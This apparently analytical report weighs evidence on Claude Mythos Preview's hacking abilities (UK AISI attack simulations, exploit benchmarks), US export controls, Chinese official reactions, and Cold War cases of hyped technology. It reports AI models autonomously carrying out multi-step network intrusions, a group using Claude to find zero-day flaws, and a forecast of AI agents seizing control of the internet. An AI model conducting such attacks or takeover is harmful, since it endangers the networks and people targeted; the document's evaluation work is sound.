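Marcus's third objection was that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. Independent tests could address that, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had access to Mythos Preview. The institute published its first results in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

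The main test was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

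| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not stated in the text |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not stated in the text |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same chance of success on each attempt, a gap of three or more successes would still arise about one time in four. Results on a second simulated network are better evidence of improvement, because the first version never completed it and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

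The tests were easier than a real attack because the networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But the model's results were still improving as its token budget approached the limit, so an attacker with more money might do better than these figures suggest.

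Like METR, UK AISI estimates time horizons, but for hacking tasks and at an 80% success rate. In February it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but UK AISI said it couldn't yet tell whether progress had sped up for good. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the test was too easy to show the model's limit.

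### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and explained why informed people had disagreed. Anthropic had produced an early version of Mythos and a much stronger one, which it gave to its partners on 7 April. Some testers had only the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so their results made Anthropic's claims look inflated. UK AISI's first test also understated the capabilities of the partners' version.

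Epoch AI separated two abilities that the announcement had treated as one. For exploiting known flaws, it combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, Mythos Preview gained full control in 16 to 18 cases on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5.

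In May Anthropic published further evidence on exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their main worry had been the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported another test, in which the model built 8 working exploits from 18 published repairs to Firefox. Many organisations don't install repairs within hours, and attackers can use the delay.

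The evidence on how well Mythos finds flaws is mixed. Across 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The Firefox team made 423 security repairs in April, 271 of them attributable to Mythos Preview. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received reports of only one minor flaw and four false alarms. He called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and noted that other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in his code.

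Curl may have had few mistakes left to find. The rise elsewhere also coincided with up to $100 million of free usage, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. It concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in this work was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

### Export controls and the Five Eyes warning

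On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, which had safeguards limiting its use for some security tasks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

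To comply with the US order, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls in this way. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

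Commerce then authorised the release of the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June it ended the order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The reported concern was about one product's safeguards, and the government published no measurement of the models' abilities. A foreign analyst might still take the order as credible confirmation from Washington of what the models could do.

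On 22 June, while the order was still in force, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed industry expectations and transform hacking and defence, and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement is close to a public intelligence estimate because it is a forecast by intelligence and security officials of what adversaries may soon be able to use.

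CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* points out that the statement does not cite secret sources or methods for its conclusion. The agencies had some evidence besides Anthropic's word, since UK AISI works with the British agency on cyber defence. Readers can't tell how much weight the agencies gave to AISI's tests, company briefings or intelligence about rivals.

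### Which claims held up

| Claim | Made by | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed for decades | Anthropic | Confirmed | Maintainers repaired them, and outsiders could inspect the code |
| It found thousands of high-severity flaws | Anthropic | Plausible, but unconfirmed in April | Reviewers had checked 198 reports |
| It was a leap in exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Confirmed | Epoch AI's index and ExploitBench |
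| It was a leap in finding flaws | Anthropic | Unresolved | More spending may explain much of the rise |
| The Firefox test was easier than a real attack | Marcus | Confirmed | The sandbox was off |
| Cheap open models can do much of the same work | Marcus and AISLE | Overstated | They did best when someone had picked out the code, and many flagged repaired code too |
| The model was only incrementally better | Marcus | Wrong on exploits | UK AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index |
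| Similar abilities would soon spread | Anthropic | Largely confirmed | GPT-5.5 matched the first version that UK AISI tested |
| The consequences could be severe | Anthropic | Unresolved | No public test used a well-defended network |

The last claim may stay unresolved for a long time. Anthropic gave defenders a head start so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. If few serious attacks follow, the warning may have been exaggerated or the repairs may have worked, and counting attacks can't show which. On 6 October Anthropic widened access by opening applications to security professionals under a new programme. The programme has three levels of access and includes a later model, Mythos 5.1.

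## How Chinese officials and scholars read American AI claims

Anthropic gave no Chinese company access to Claude Mythos Preview, so unless China's spies had gained access some other way, officials in Beijing had to judge the model from what Americans published about it. The minister of state security was the most senior official to comment publicly, and state newspapers, security executives and engineers have also commented.

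### The minister's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police agency, published a signed article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) calls it the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks.

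Chen lists six risks: to political security, cybersecurity, secrets, the balance of global technology, social governance and the conduct of war. He places the American models under cybersecurity, where he describes a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and defence. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」* ("State security minister lists AI's 'six major risks'") reproduces the Chinese wording. Chen sees Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as marking a change in which AI greatly speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malware. He says hacking has entered a phase of "AI versus AI", with both attack and defence fully automated.

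The passage in which Chen, China's spy chief, names two US AI models as a cyber threat cites no test, source or incident. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, worked from the full Chinese text and found no example of an attack. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, adds that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen had firmer evidence for his sixth risk because he could cite the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to analyse intelligence and identify targets.

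Chen could have taken his account of the models from open sources. He writes that some countries and organisations can find many vulnerabilities quickly, connect them into attack paths and complete complex hacking tasks. Anthropic had claimed the first two abilities for Mythos in April, and the British tests had measured something like the third.

He may also have had Chinese evidence. According to Martin, Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that a Chinese-speaking group was using Claude to search for vulnerabilities automatically and had found several zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, a claim the ministry can check more easily than any foreign agency can.

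Chen's judgement of what the models can do is close to that of independent testers, but his view of the danger is harder to check. Martin notes that vulnerability reports have reached record levels since June, while cyberattacks have not risen in proportion.

Chen also has a reason to accept an alarming claim about a foreign product without much checking. He uses the six risks to argue for firmer party leadership, stronger security reviews and a new platform to supervise AI security and give early warnings, all of which would probably give his ministry more influence.

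### One article, two audiences

China's state media also summarised the article for foreign readers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's warning that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, and that "some countries and organizations" can now carry out sophisticated attacks. It does not mention Mythos, GPT-5.5-Cyber or the companies that make them. An American analyst who relied on this official English summary would not have known that China's intelligence chief had a view of either model.

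The omission may only have saved space, but Beijing also had a diplomatic reason for it. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet on 24 September, with AI on the agenda. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University quoted by Infobae, thinks the Chinese article was itself a message for those talks. In his reading, Beijing drew a red line by presenting foreign models as an active threat, and told companies on both sides that it would not trade away control of its data for an international safety agreement.

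Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that Chen had timed his article to answer Dario Amodei and other American executives, who were calling for slower AI development that weekend. Chen didn't mention their calls. Bloomberg also observed that he views AI mainly in terms of political control, technological independence and rivalry. The first risk he named was fake videos and automated accounts that could turn the public against the Communist Party.

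Public texts like this one are weak evidence of what a ministry privately believes. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that Chen's ministry regards Mythos as a major advance. If it does, there might be an 80% chance that Chen would name the model in such an article. If his staff think Anthropic exaggerated, there might still be a 60% chance, because citing a famous American model helps his case for more supervision. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and the article raises the analyst's estimate only to 57%.

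The ministry may also know much that it would never publish. Martin points out that Chen did not discuss AI in China's own hacking operations, which Beijing routinely denies. Leaked documents reported earlier in the year appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. An agency with that kind of experience could itself test many of American companies' claims about AI and hacking, at least for models it can obtain.

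### The replies to Amodei

Amodei's essay appeared the day before Chen's article. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei forecast that, without an agreed slowdown, large groups of AI agents might be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to 12 months. He also said a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

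Chinese officials replied mainly to the second claim and its accompanying requests. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), its editorial objected to proposals to ban chip sales, tighten security to stop the theft of model weights, and act against "distillation", which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers.

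No passage quoted in these reports contradicts Amodei's forecast about the internet. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes a Global Times editorial warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". The newspaper therefore shares Amodei's premise that people could lose control of AI, but uses it to argue against his remedy.

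Chinese officials could easily have used this occasion to call the forecast a sales pitch if they thought it was one. They may have stayed silent only because they had something more urgent to attack, since restrictions on chips hurt Chinese firms whether or not the forecast comes true. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that, from Beijing's side, it was unclear what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington withheld the computing power needed to build advanced models.

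A Chinese reader could also mistake the essay for American policy. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, but he cited rivalry with China as his reason and said that "whoever wins AI wins". That is the strongest claim about how decisive the race is, and a Chinese analyst has more reason to act on it when the president says it than when a chief executive does.

Distillation matters to intelligence estimates as well as to trade. In the week before the essay, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude and GPT by "aggressive, malicious" means. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the Americans are right, part of the quality of Chinese models comes from American ones, and China would find it harder to keep pace if American companies stopped selling their best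 models. This gives both governments a motive to slant the facts.

### American claims about China

Chinese state media recognise that American companies can profit from exaggeration. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retells an investigation by the Wired reporter Taylor Lorenz into Build American AI. The group is linked to a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marketing agencies offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to promote American AI and, later, to present China's progress as a threat. Some didn't disclose who was paying.

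People's Daily then argues that American intelligence belongs to the same campaign. It calls ODNI's 2026 threat assessment "hysterical" and lists it alongside the influencers, congressional hearings and an American government evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But it offers no evidence that the campaign influenced the assessment, which came out in March. It also misquotes the assessment by inserting the word "strategic" into ODNI's description of China as "the most capable competitor" in AI.

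People's Daily applies this suspicion to American claims about China, but neither Chen nor Global Times, in its June report on Mythos, applied it to Anthropic's claims about its own model. The difference suits Beijing, because doubting the claims about China helps it oppose export controls and accepting Anthropic's claims helps it justify spending on security. The difference may also reflect the evidence, since testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, while no public evidence supports the claim that China has a secret AGI programme.

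### Engineers and the trade press

Chinese commentators further from government doubted Anthropic's motives more openly but still mostly accepted its technical claims. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions from April 2026, describes the mood as "slightly-grudging esteem" and finds few observers who loudly questioned what the model could do. Claude is nicknamed "anti-China AI" in China because of Amodei's politics, and Anthropic doesn't officially offer it there, but many Chinese programmers use it anyway. Their experience with earlier versions may have made the claims about Mythos easier to believe.

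Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, suggested that Anthropic had found a new line of business. The company could announce that dangerous hackers were six months to a year behind, then charge for its Mythos model as a defence. "Collecting protection money makes money too", the commentary remarked. It also took the model's strength seriously, warning that if the best American models were no longer on sale, trailing laboratories couldn't learn from their answers and would struggle to find out how they worked. Foreign intelligence analysts would find those models harder to study too.

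A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an said that if everything in Anthropic's technical account was true, half the people in his field might as well jump in a river. He then explained that he was exaggerating, since the flaws Anthropic had published would not let anyone empty a user's Alipay account. He thought the real change was that hacking would need much less skill.

China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried most that Chinese firms would be shut out of Project Glasswing. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software as American ones. Glasswing's members would learn about flaws in that software early and repair them, while Chinese firms would have to find the flaws themselves. IDC's argument depends on Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found a great many serious flaws, and outsiders could not check that claim in April.

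The loudest Chinese endorsement of Mythos came from a competitor, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who told a Beijing conference on 24 June that Mythos amounted to a "nuclear weapon" for hacking. 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) ("Zhou Hongyi: AI upends the cybersecurity industry") reports that he then launched a product, Tulongfeng, and said it had the same capability. He said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The rest may still be awaiting review. The page is labelled as company publicity.

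Zhou needed his audience to believe Anthropic, because a rival's frightening product helped him sell his own. His praise for Mythos therefore doesn't independently confirm its abilities. An American analyst who reads that China has matched Mythos may not realize that the claim is a Chinese company's marketing, built on an American company's announcement. HotNews' *China anunță că are un model AI la fel de puternic* ("China announces it has an AI model just as powerful"), which relays a Reuters report, attributes the claim to 360 in its text but to China in its headline.

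Some facts also changed in Chinese coverage of Mythos. In *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* ("China launches 'Bedrock Shield' against new cyberattacks"), a Global Times report from the same conference, Ma (2026) wrote that Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing under the American government's coordination. Anthropic had announced only discussions with officials. A reader who accepts Ma's version would mistake a private company's sales programme for a state project.

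### Chinese policy before and after Mythos

The clearest response to Mythos in China was the Bedrock Shield that Ma describes. Zhou's company and a group of chip, operating-system and cloud firms started it at the June conference, 11 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, to find and repair flaws in Chinese software. Zhou presented it as China's answer to Glasswing, but it is an industry scheme that requires little of the companies that join. There is much less evidence that Mythos changed government policy.

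| Date | Chinese step | Could Mythos have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo to rely on China's own technology and put applications first | No, it came a year earlier |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy and government | No |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan that says China will "explore" paths to general AI | No, it came a month earlier |
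| June 2026 | Bedrock Shield | Yes, its founder said so |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen calls for an AI supervision platform | In part, since hacking is one of his six risks |
| 14 September 2026 | Internet regulator issues a new version of its AI governance framework | Possibly, but it concentrates on autonomous agents and robots |

Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) reports that Xi called at the April 2025 session for mobilising the whole country's resources, becoming self-reliant and emphasising applications. Chen repeated this line in nearly the same words 17 months later, as Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) shows. Cowhig also lists the six areas of the AI Plus plan, which are science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

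American claims from before Mythos might have influenced these plans, but Beijing had a more obvious reason to seek self-reliance. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chinese officials could see the effects. The Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI also predates Mythos. An American executive's forecast might have added urgency, but the dates alone don't show how much influence it had compared with the chip controls or DeepSeek's success.

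The emphasis on applications is some evidence that Beijing doesn't accept the American forecast that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. A government that accepted this forecast would probably concentrate its computing power on a few laboratories. But a plan written for every ministry and province would stress factories and hospitals whatever Beijing believed, and it would not mention a secret programme. Chen himself calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among the major powers, which suggests a race, although he does not identify a point at which one country would win.

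Some Chinese technologists also doubt the American approach. Zhou told his audience that China should not simply copy foreign companies' reliance on computing power and ever stronger models. He recommended combining existing models with expert knowledge and databases of known flaws, which is what his company sells. His advice also suits a country short of advanced chips, so it is hard to tell whether he would recommend it without the shortage.

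People at the leading laboratories may be racing for reasons unrelated to American announcements. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's core calculations. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI openly and cheaply. He wrote that slowing his own work would be pointless because other companies would build the same models and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". A more accurate estimate of Mythos would not have changed his reasoning, because he was judging progress largely by what AI could already do in his own job.

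## Earlier cases of promoted technology in intelligence estimates

It may take decades to learn how far American claims about AI have changed Beijing's private estimates, because governments release such records slowly. The partly open archives from the Cold War and the 1980s include four cases in which people with something to gain promoted a technology and governments had to judge whether to believe them.

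### The Soviet nuclear bomber

On 1 December 1958 the American trade magazine Aviation Week ran an article headlined "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber". The article claimed that the aircraft had been flying around Moscow for at least two months and that the Soviet Union had a four-year lead. *Fakes that pay off*, a history from Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums, reports that the article put the thrust of the atomic engines at 70,000 pounds.

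The United States had been trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft for 12 years and was spending about $100 million a year on it, according to Time's *Armed Forces*. Aviation Week's editorial complained that the Soviets had "beaten us needlessly". New Zealand Press Association's *Atom-Powered Bomber* reported that some Defense Department officials thought there was some truth in the story, though they wanted to study it. Senator Dennis Chávez, who chaired the subcommittee on military spending, promptly said that President Eisenhower could have all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft. The Press (1958), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted a manager at the Ohio plant developing the American engine, who knew nothing about the Soviet aircraft but said that his own engine, of the same type, had proved workable.

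Contractors and their supporters in Congress stood to gain if people believed the story, though there is no evidence that any of them invented it. Ingenium suggests two possible sources for the story. One is a secret CIA bulletin from September 1958 about a new delta-wing bomber seen at a Moscow factory airfield, which Western analysts called Bounder. The other is a technical briefing that General Electric prepared in November for officials of the American programme. If the magazine that published the story used both, it may have attached American engineering ideas to a Soviet jet.

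Eisenhower denied the report on 10 December, saying there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" that the Soviets had flown a nuclear-powered aircraft. American analysts were less definite about what Bounder might become, writing in an estimate quoted in *Soviet Atomic Bombers* that a nuclear design "cannot be excluded at this time". According to the same paper, Moscow never considered Bounder as a nuclear testbed and later abandoned it. The public record doesn't show whether the article influenced the analysts' wording.

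Aviation Week's retrospective *1958* called the magazine's own report the product of "an elaborate hoax" that helped to extend funding for a few more years. Washington ended the programme in 1961, so at $100 million a year the report can't have added much more than $200 million in spending. The real figure is probably far lower, since Congress had been funding the aircraft long before the report appeared.

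American test flights had meanwhile misled, or at least alarmed, the Soviets. According to an article in the CIA's journal, the US Air Force flew modified B-36 bombers 47 times between 1955 and 1957 to test radiation shielding. The bombers carried a small reactor that never powered them. Soviet intelligence learned of one flight, and Soviet planners correctly took it as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. By the early 1960s the Soviets were flying a reactor on a bomber of their own. The American programme had thus encouraged the Soviet effort that its own supporters cited as a reason for more money, much as the spiral model predicts.

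### The missile gap

CIA (1975) recounts that in December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet intercontinental missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash effort. Khrushchev's boasts added to this fear, as did the US Air Force, which would operate most of the weapons that the United States built in response.

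The agencies had little direct evidence, so they reasoned from what Soviet planners might want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases and then judged whether Moscow would pay for that many. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), the resulting estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's figure of 185 fell within that range, but for mid-1963 the Air Force expected 640 missiles while the other agencies expected 350 to 450. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would never settle for deterring an attack and were aiming at "decisive military superiority". The agencies disagreed most about the later years, for which they had the least evidence.

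By August 1960, according to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies still couldn't positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range. They split four ways over the size of the Soviet programme. The CIA's director and the Air Force backed different figures, the State Department and the Joint Staff placed it between those two, and the Army and Navy backed a fourth estimate. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that his colleagues were overestimating because they had set it aside as insufficient. He had a point, but the failure to find sites was weak evidence because the agencies had seen little of the country.

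The table gives the number of launchers the main groups expected the Soviets to have in mid-1961. The middle row comes from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| When the agencies made the estimate | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | About 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

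Knowing each agency's interests would not have told a reader which estimate to believe. A high estimate of Soviet missiles helped the Air Force argue for more of its own, and Gresham writes that the head of its Strategic Air Command wanted about 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the country eventually built. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate suited them. The CIA was not buying missiles, yet its August 1960 estimate was much closer to the Air Force's than to the true number.

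The public heard the high estimates of Soviet missile strength. A National Security Agency employee later recalled press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers when the United States had none. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In June 1961, the CIA admitted that estimates of Soviet missile strength relied on indirect evidence and that the trends were "at best only dimly seen" (CIA, 1961). Three months later, in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Much of the evidence came from satellite photographs, along with intercepted communications and spies. By then the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put such missiles,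 and had found five confirmed or possible sites.

A rough calculation shows why this was so persuasive. Analysts assumed that new sites had eight launchers each, so 150 launchers would have meant about 19 sites. A search with an even chance of spotting each site would find five or fewer only about 3% of the time. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 250 by mid-1963.

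The error had lasted nearly four years. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the old estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", though the agency has an obvious interest in that verdict. It also says that Eisenhower and Kennedy both struggled to make policy in response. American missile production had sped up in the meantime, so by 1961 the United States was far ahead.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

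In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for it, and most of the staff came from private firms. *Toward the Future*, a working paper from MIT, describes the technical work as experiments in logic processing and parallel computing, in which many processors share a task. Japan was an American ally and published its plans, so foreign governments could learn its intentions without spying, but they had to judge whether the plan would work.

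Some of the loudest warnings came from Americans. Edward Feigenbaum led one of the main groups building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that this kind of work would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort. Feigenbaum knew the Japanese project well, but his own field would also have received much of the money for such an effort. John McCarthy, another leading AI researcher who would have benefited from the scare, criticised the book's "apocalyptic language" in a draft review, saying it suggested that only one country's computer industry could survive (McCarthy 1983).

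*Project START* describes the American consortium MCC, Europe's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey programme as responses to "Japan's challenge". The Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Japan's project was one of the arguments for it. *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) describes the initiative as a ten-year, $1 billion programme to keep the United States ahead of its technological rivals. Computer scientists called the programme unrealistic from the start.

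The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending $400 million. According to a press report on San José State University's website, it had missed many of its goals and hadn't produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. On these figures, the Pentagon alone had planned to spend two and a half times as much as the project it was worried about, though its programme covered military applications that Japan's did not.

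The Pentagon's own Strategic Computing programme did little better. Roland's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), has a section titled "The Tyranny of the Demonstration" and a late chapter titled "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". By the end, American planners had shifted their attention from machine intelligence to supercomputers. Some of the research on parallel computing was useful, but the programme didn't deliver the machine intelligence it had promised.

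Ciocca and colleagues blame the programme's failure for an "AI winter", when the military and other funders avoided large investments in AI and abandoned promising areas of research. If they are right, the scare harmed the United States beyond the $1 billion, because officials who had overestimated AI in the early 1980s went on to underestimate it.

### Teller's X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on defences against Soviet missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). One proposed weapon was the X-ray laser, which would turn part of the energy of an exploding nuclear bomb into beams that could destroy distant missiles. Its main promoter was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which was developing the laser.

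GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a study by Congress's audit agency, describes what Teller told officials. In December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that results from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, that a more powerful version called Super-Excalibur could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force with a single device the size of an executive desk. At the time Super-Excalibur was mainly a theory, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion.

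Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programmes, drafted corrections to Teller's letters to Keyworth and Nitze. In his draft to Keyworth, he replaced Teller's claim with the weaker "solid qualitative agreement" and noted that basic physics questions remained open. In his draft to Nitze, he called a weapon like the one Teller had described "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send either letter, and he didn't. Woodruff gave Keyworth and Nitze his views in person, but Nitze received no written correction to Teller's letter.

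In April 1985 Teller's protégé, Lowell Wood, also briefed the CIA's director, William Casey, on the claims. Two of the achievements he described relied on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong, and he revised the briefing that summer. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey. According to GAO, an American laser mattered to estimates of the Soviet Union because, if the Soviets could build one too, American satellites would be vulnerable and SDI's designers would have to plan for that. Some foreign officials reasoned in the same way in 2026 when they took Claude Mythos as a sign of what hostile countries would soon have.

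Hours before Teller met Reagan in June 1985, Keyworth sent the White House chief of staff a memo, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* (Keyworth, 1985), warning of "rather startling claims" for a laser whose feasibility was uncertain. He expected Teller to ask for $50 million to $80 million and to argue that the Soviets were working on the laser while Americans were not. In fact, the United States was funding the research. Teller had about 15 minutes with the president. That evening Reagan wrote in his diary that Congress was "cutting our research funds at a critical moment". No minutes of the meeting survive, so it isn't clear how much of that view came from Teller.

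GAO found that the laboratory's official presentations, including Woodruff's own, contained many statements similar to Teller's, and the scientists it interviewed disagreed about how accurate Teller had been. In a separate Energy Department inquiry, most officials consulted felt that nobody had misled them. But GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not check whether they were correct, so the comparison shows only that Teller wasn't alone in his optimism. A congressman called GAO's report inaccurate, misleading and biased, and GAO refused to retract it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

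The laboratory had also made its forecasts hard to score. Its dates for the first version of the laser assumed budgets it never received, so any missed date could be blamed on Congress. Even Woodruff, in his unsent letter to Nitze, wrote that the goal was within reach for about $150 million a year.

By the late 1980s American officials recognised that beam weapons were a long way off, and SDI turned to small rocket interceptors. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* puts spending on SDI's beam weapons between 1985 and 1993 at $4.9 billion, excluding the X-ray laser, which the Energy Department ran. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985 and, by his account, the laboratory reduced him to entry-level status. He won a promise of a suitable job only after his complaint became public in 1987.

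### What Soviet specialists made of Star Wars

The Soviet side of this case is unusually well documented. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Shortly after Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov assessed beam weapons of the kind SDI hoped to build. It concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet engineers could judge American promises against their own experience, because their laser programme for missile defence had failed and closed in 1978.

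The commission was broadly right, but it did not stop the Soviet response. Defence ministries proposed a large programme of ground-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and research on lasers in space to match SDI, and the leadership approved it in July 1985. Podvig found that most of the projects already existed. One space laser, Skif, dated from 1976. The industry also added nearly all of its rocket and satellite programmes to the package, probably because it expected this to make funding easier to get.

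Two years later, in July 1987, Soviet leaders considered a set of cheaper countermeasures, such as better decoys and missiles that burned out sooner or spun to spread a laser's heat. Most used proven technology. Podvig argues that these plans gave the leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions, and by September work on Skif's successor had stopped.

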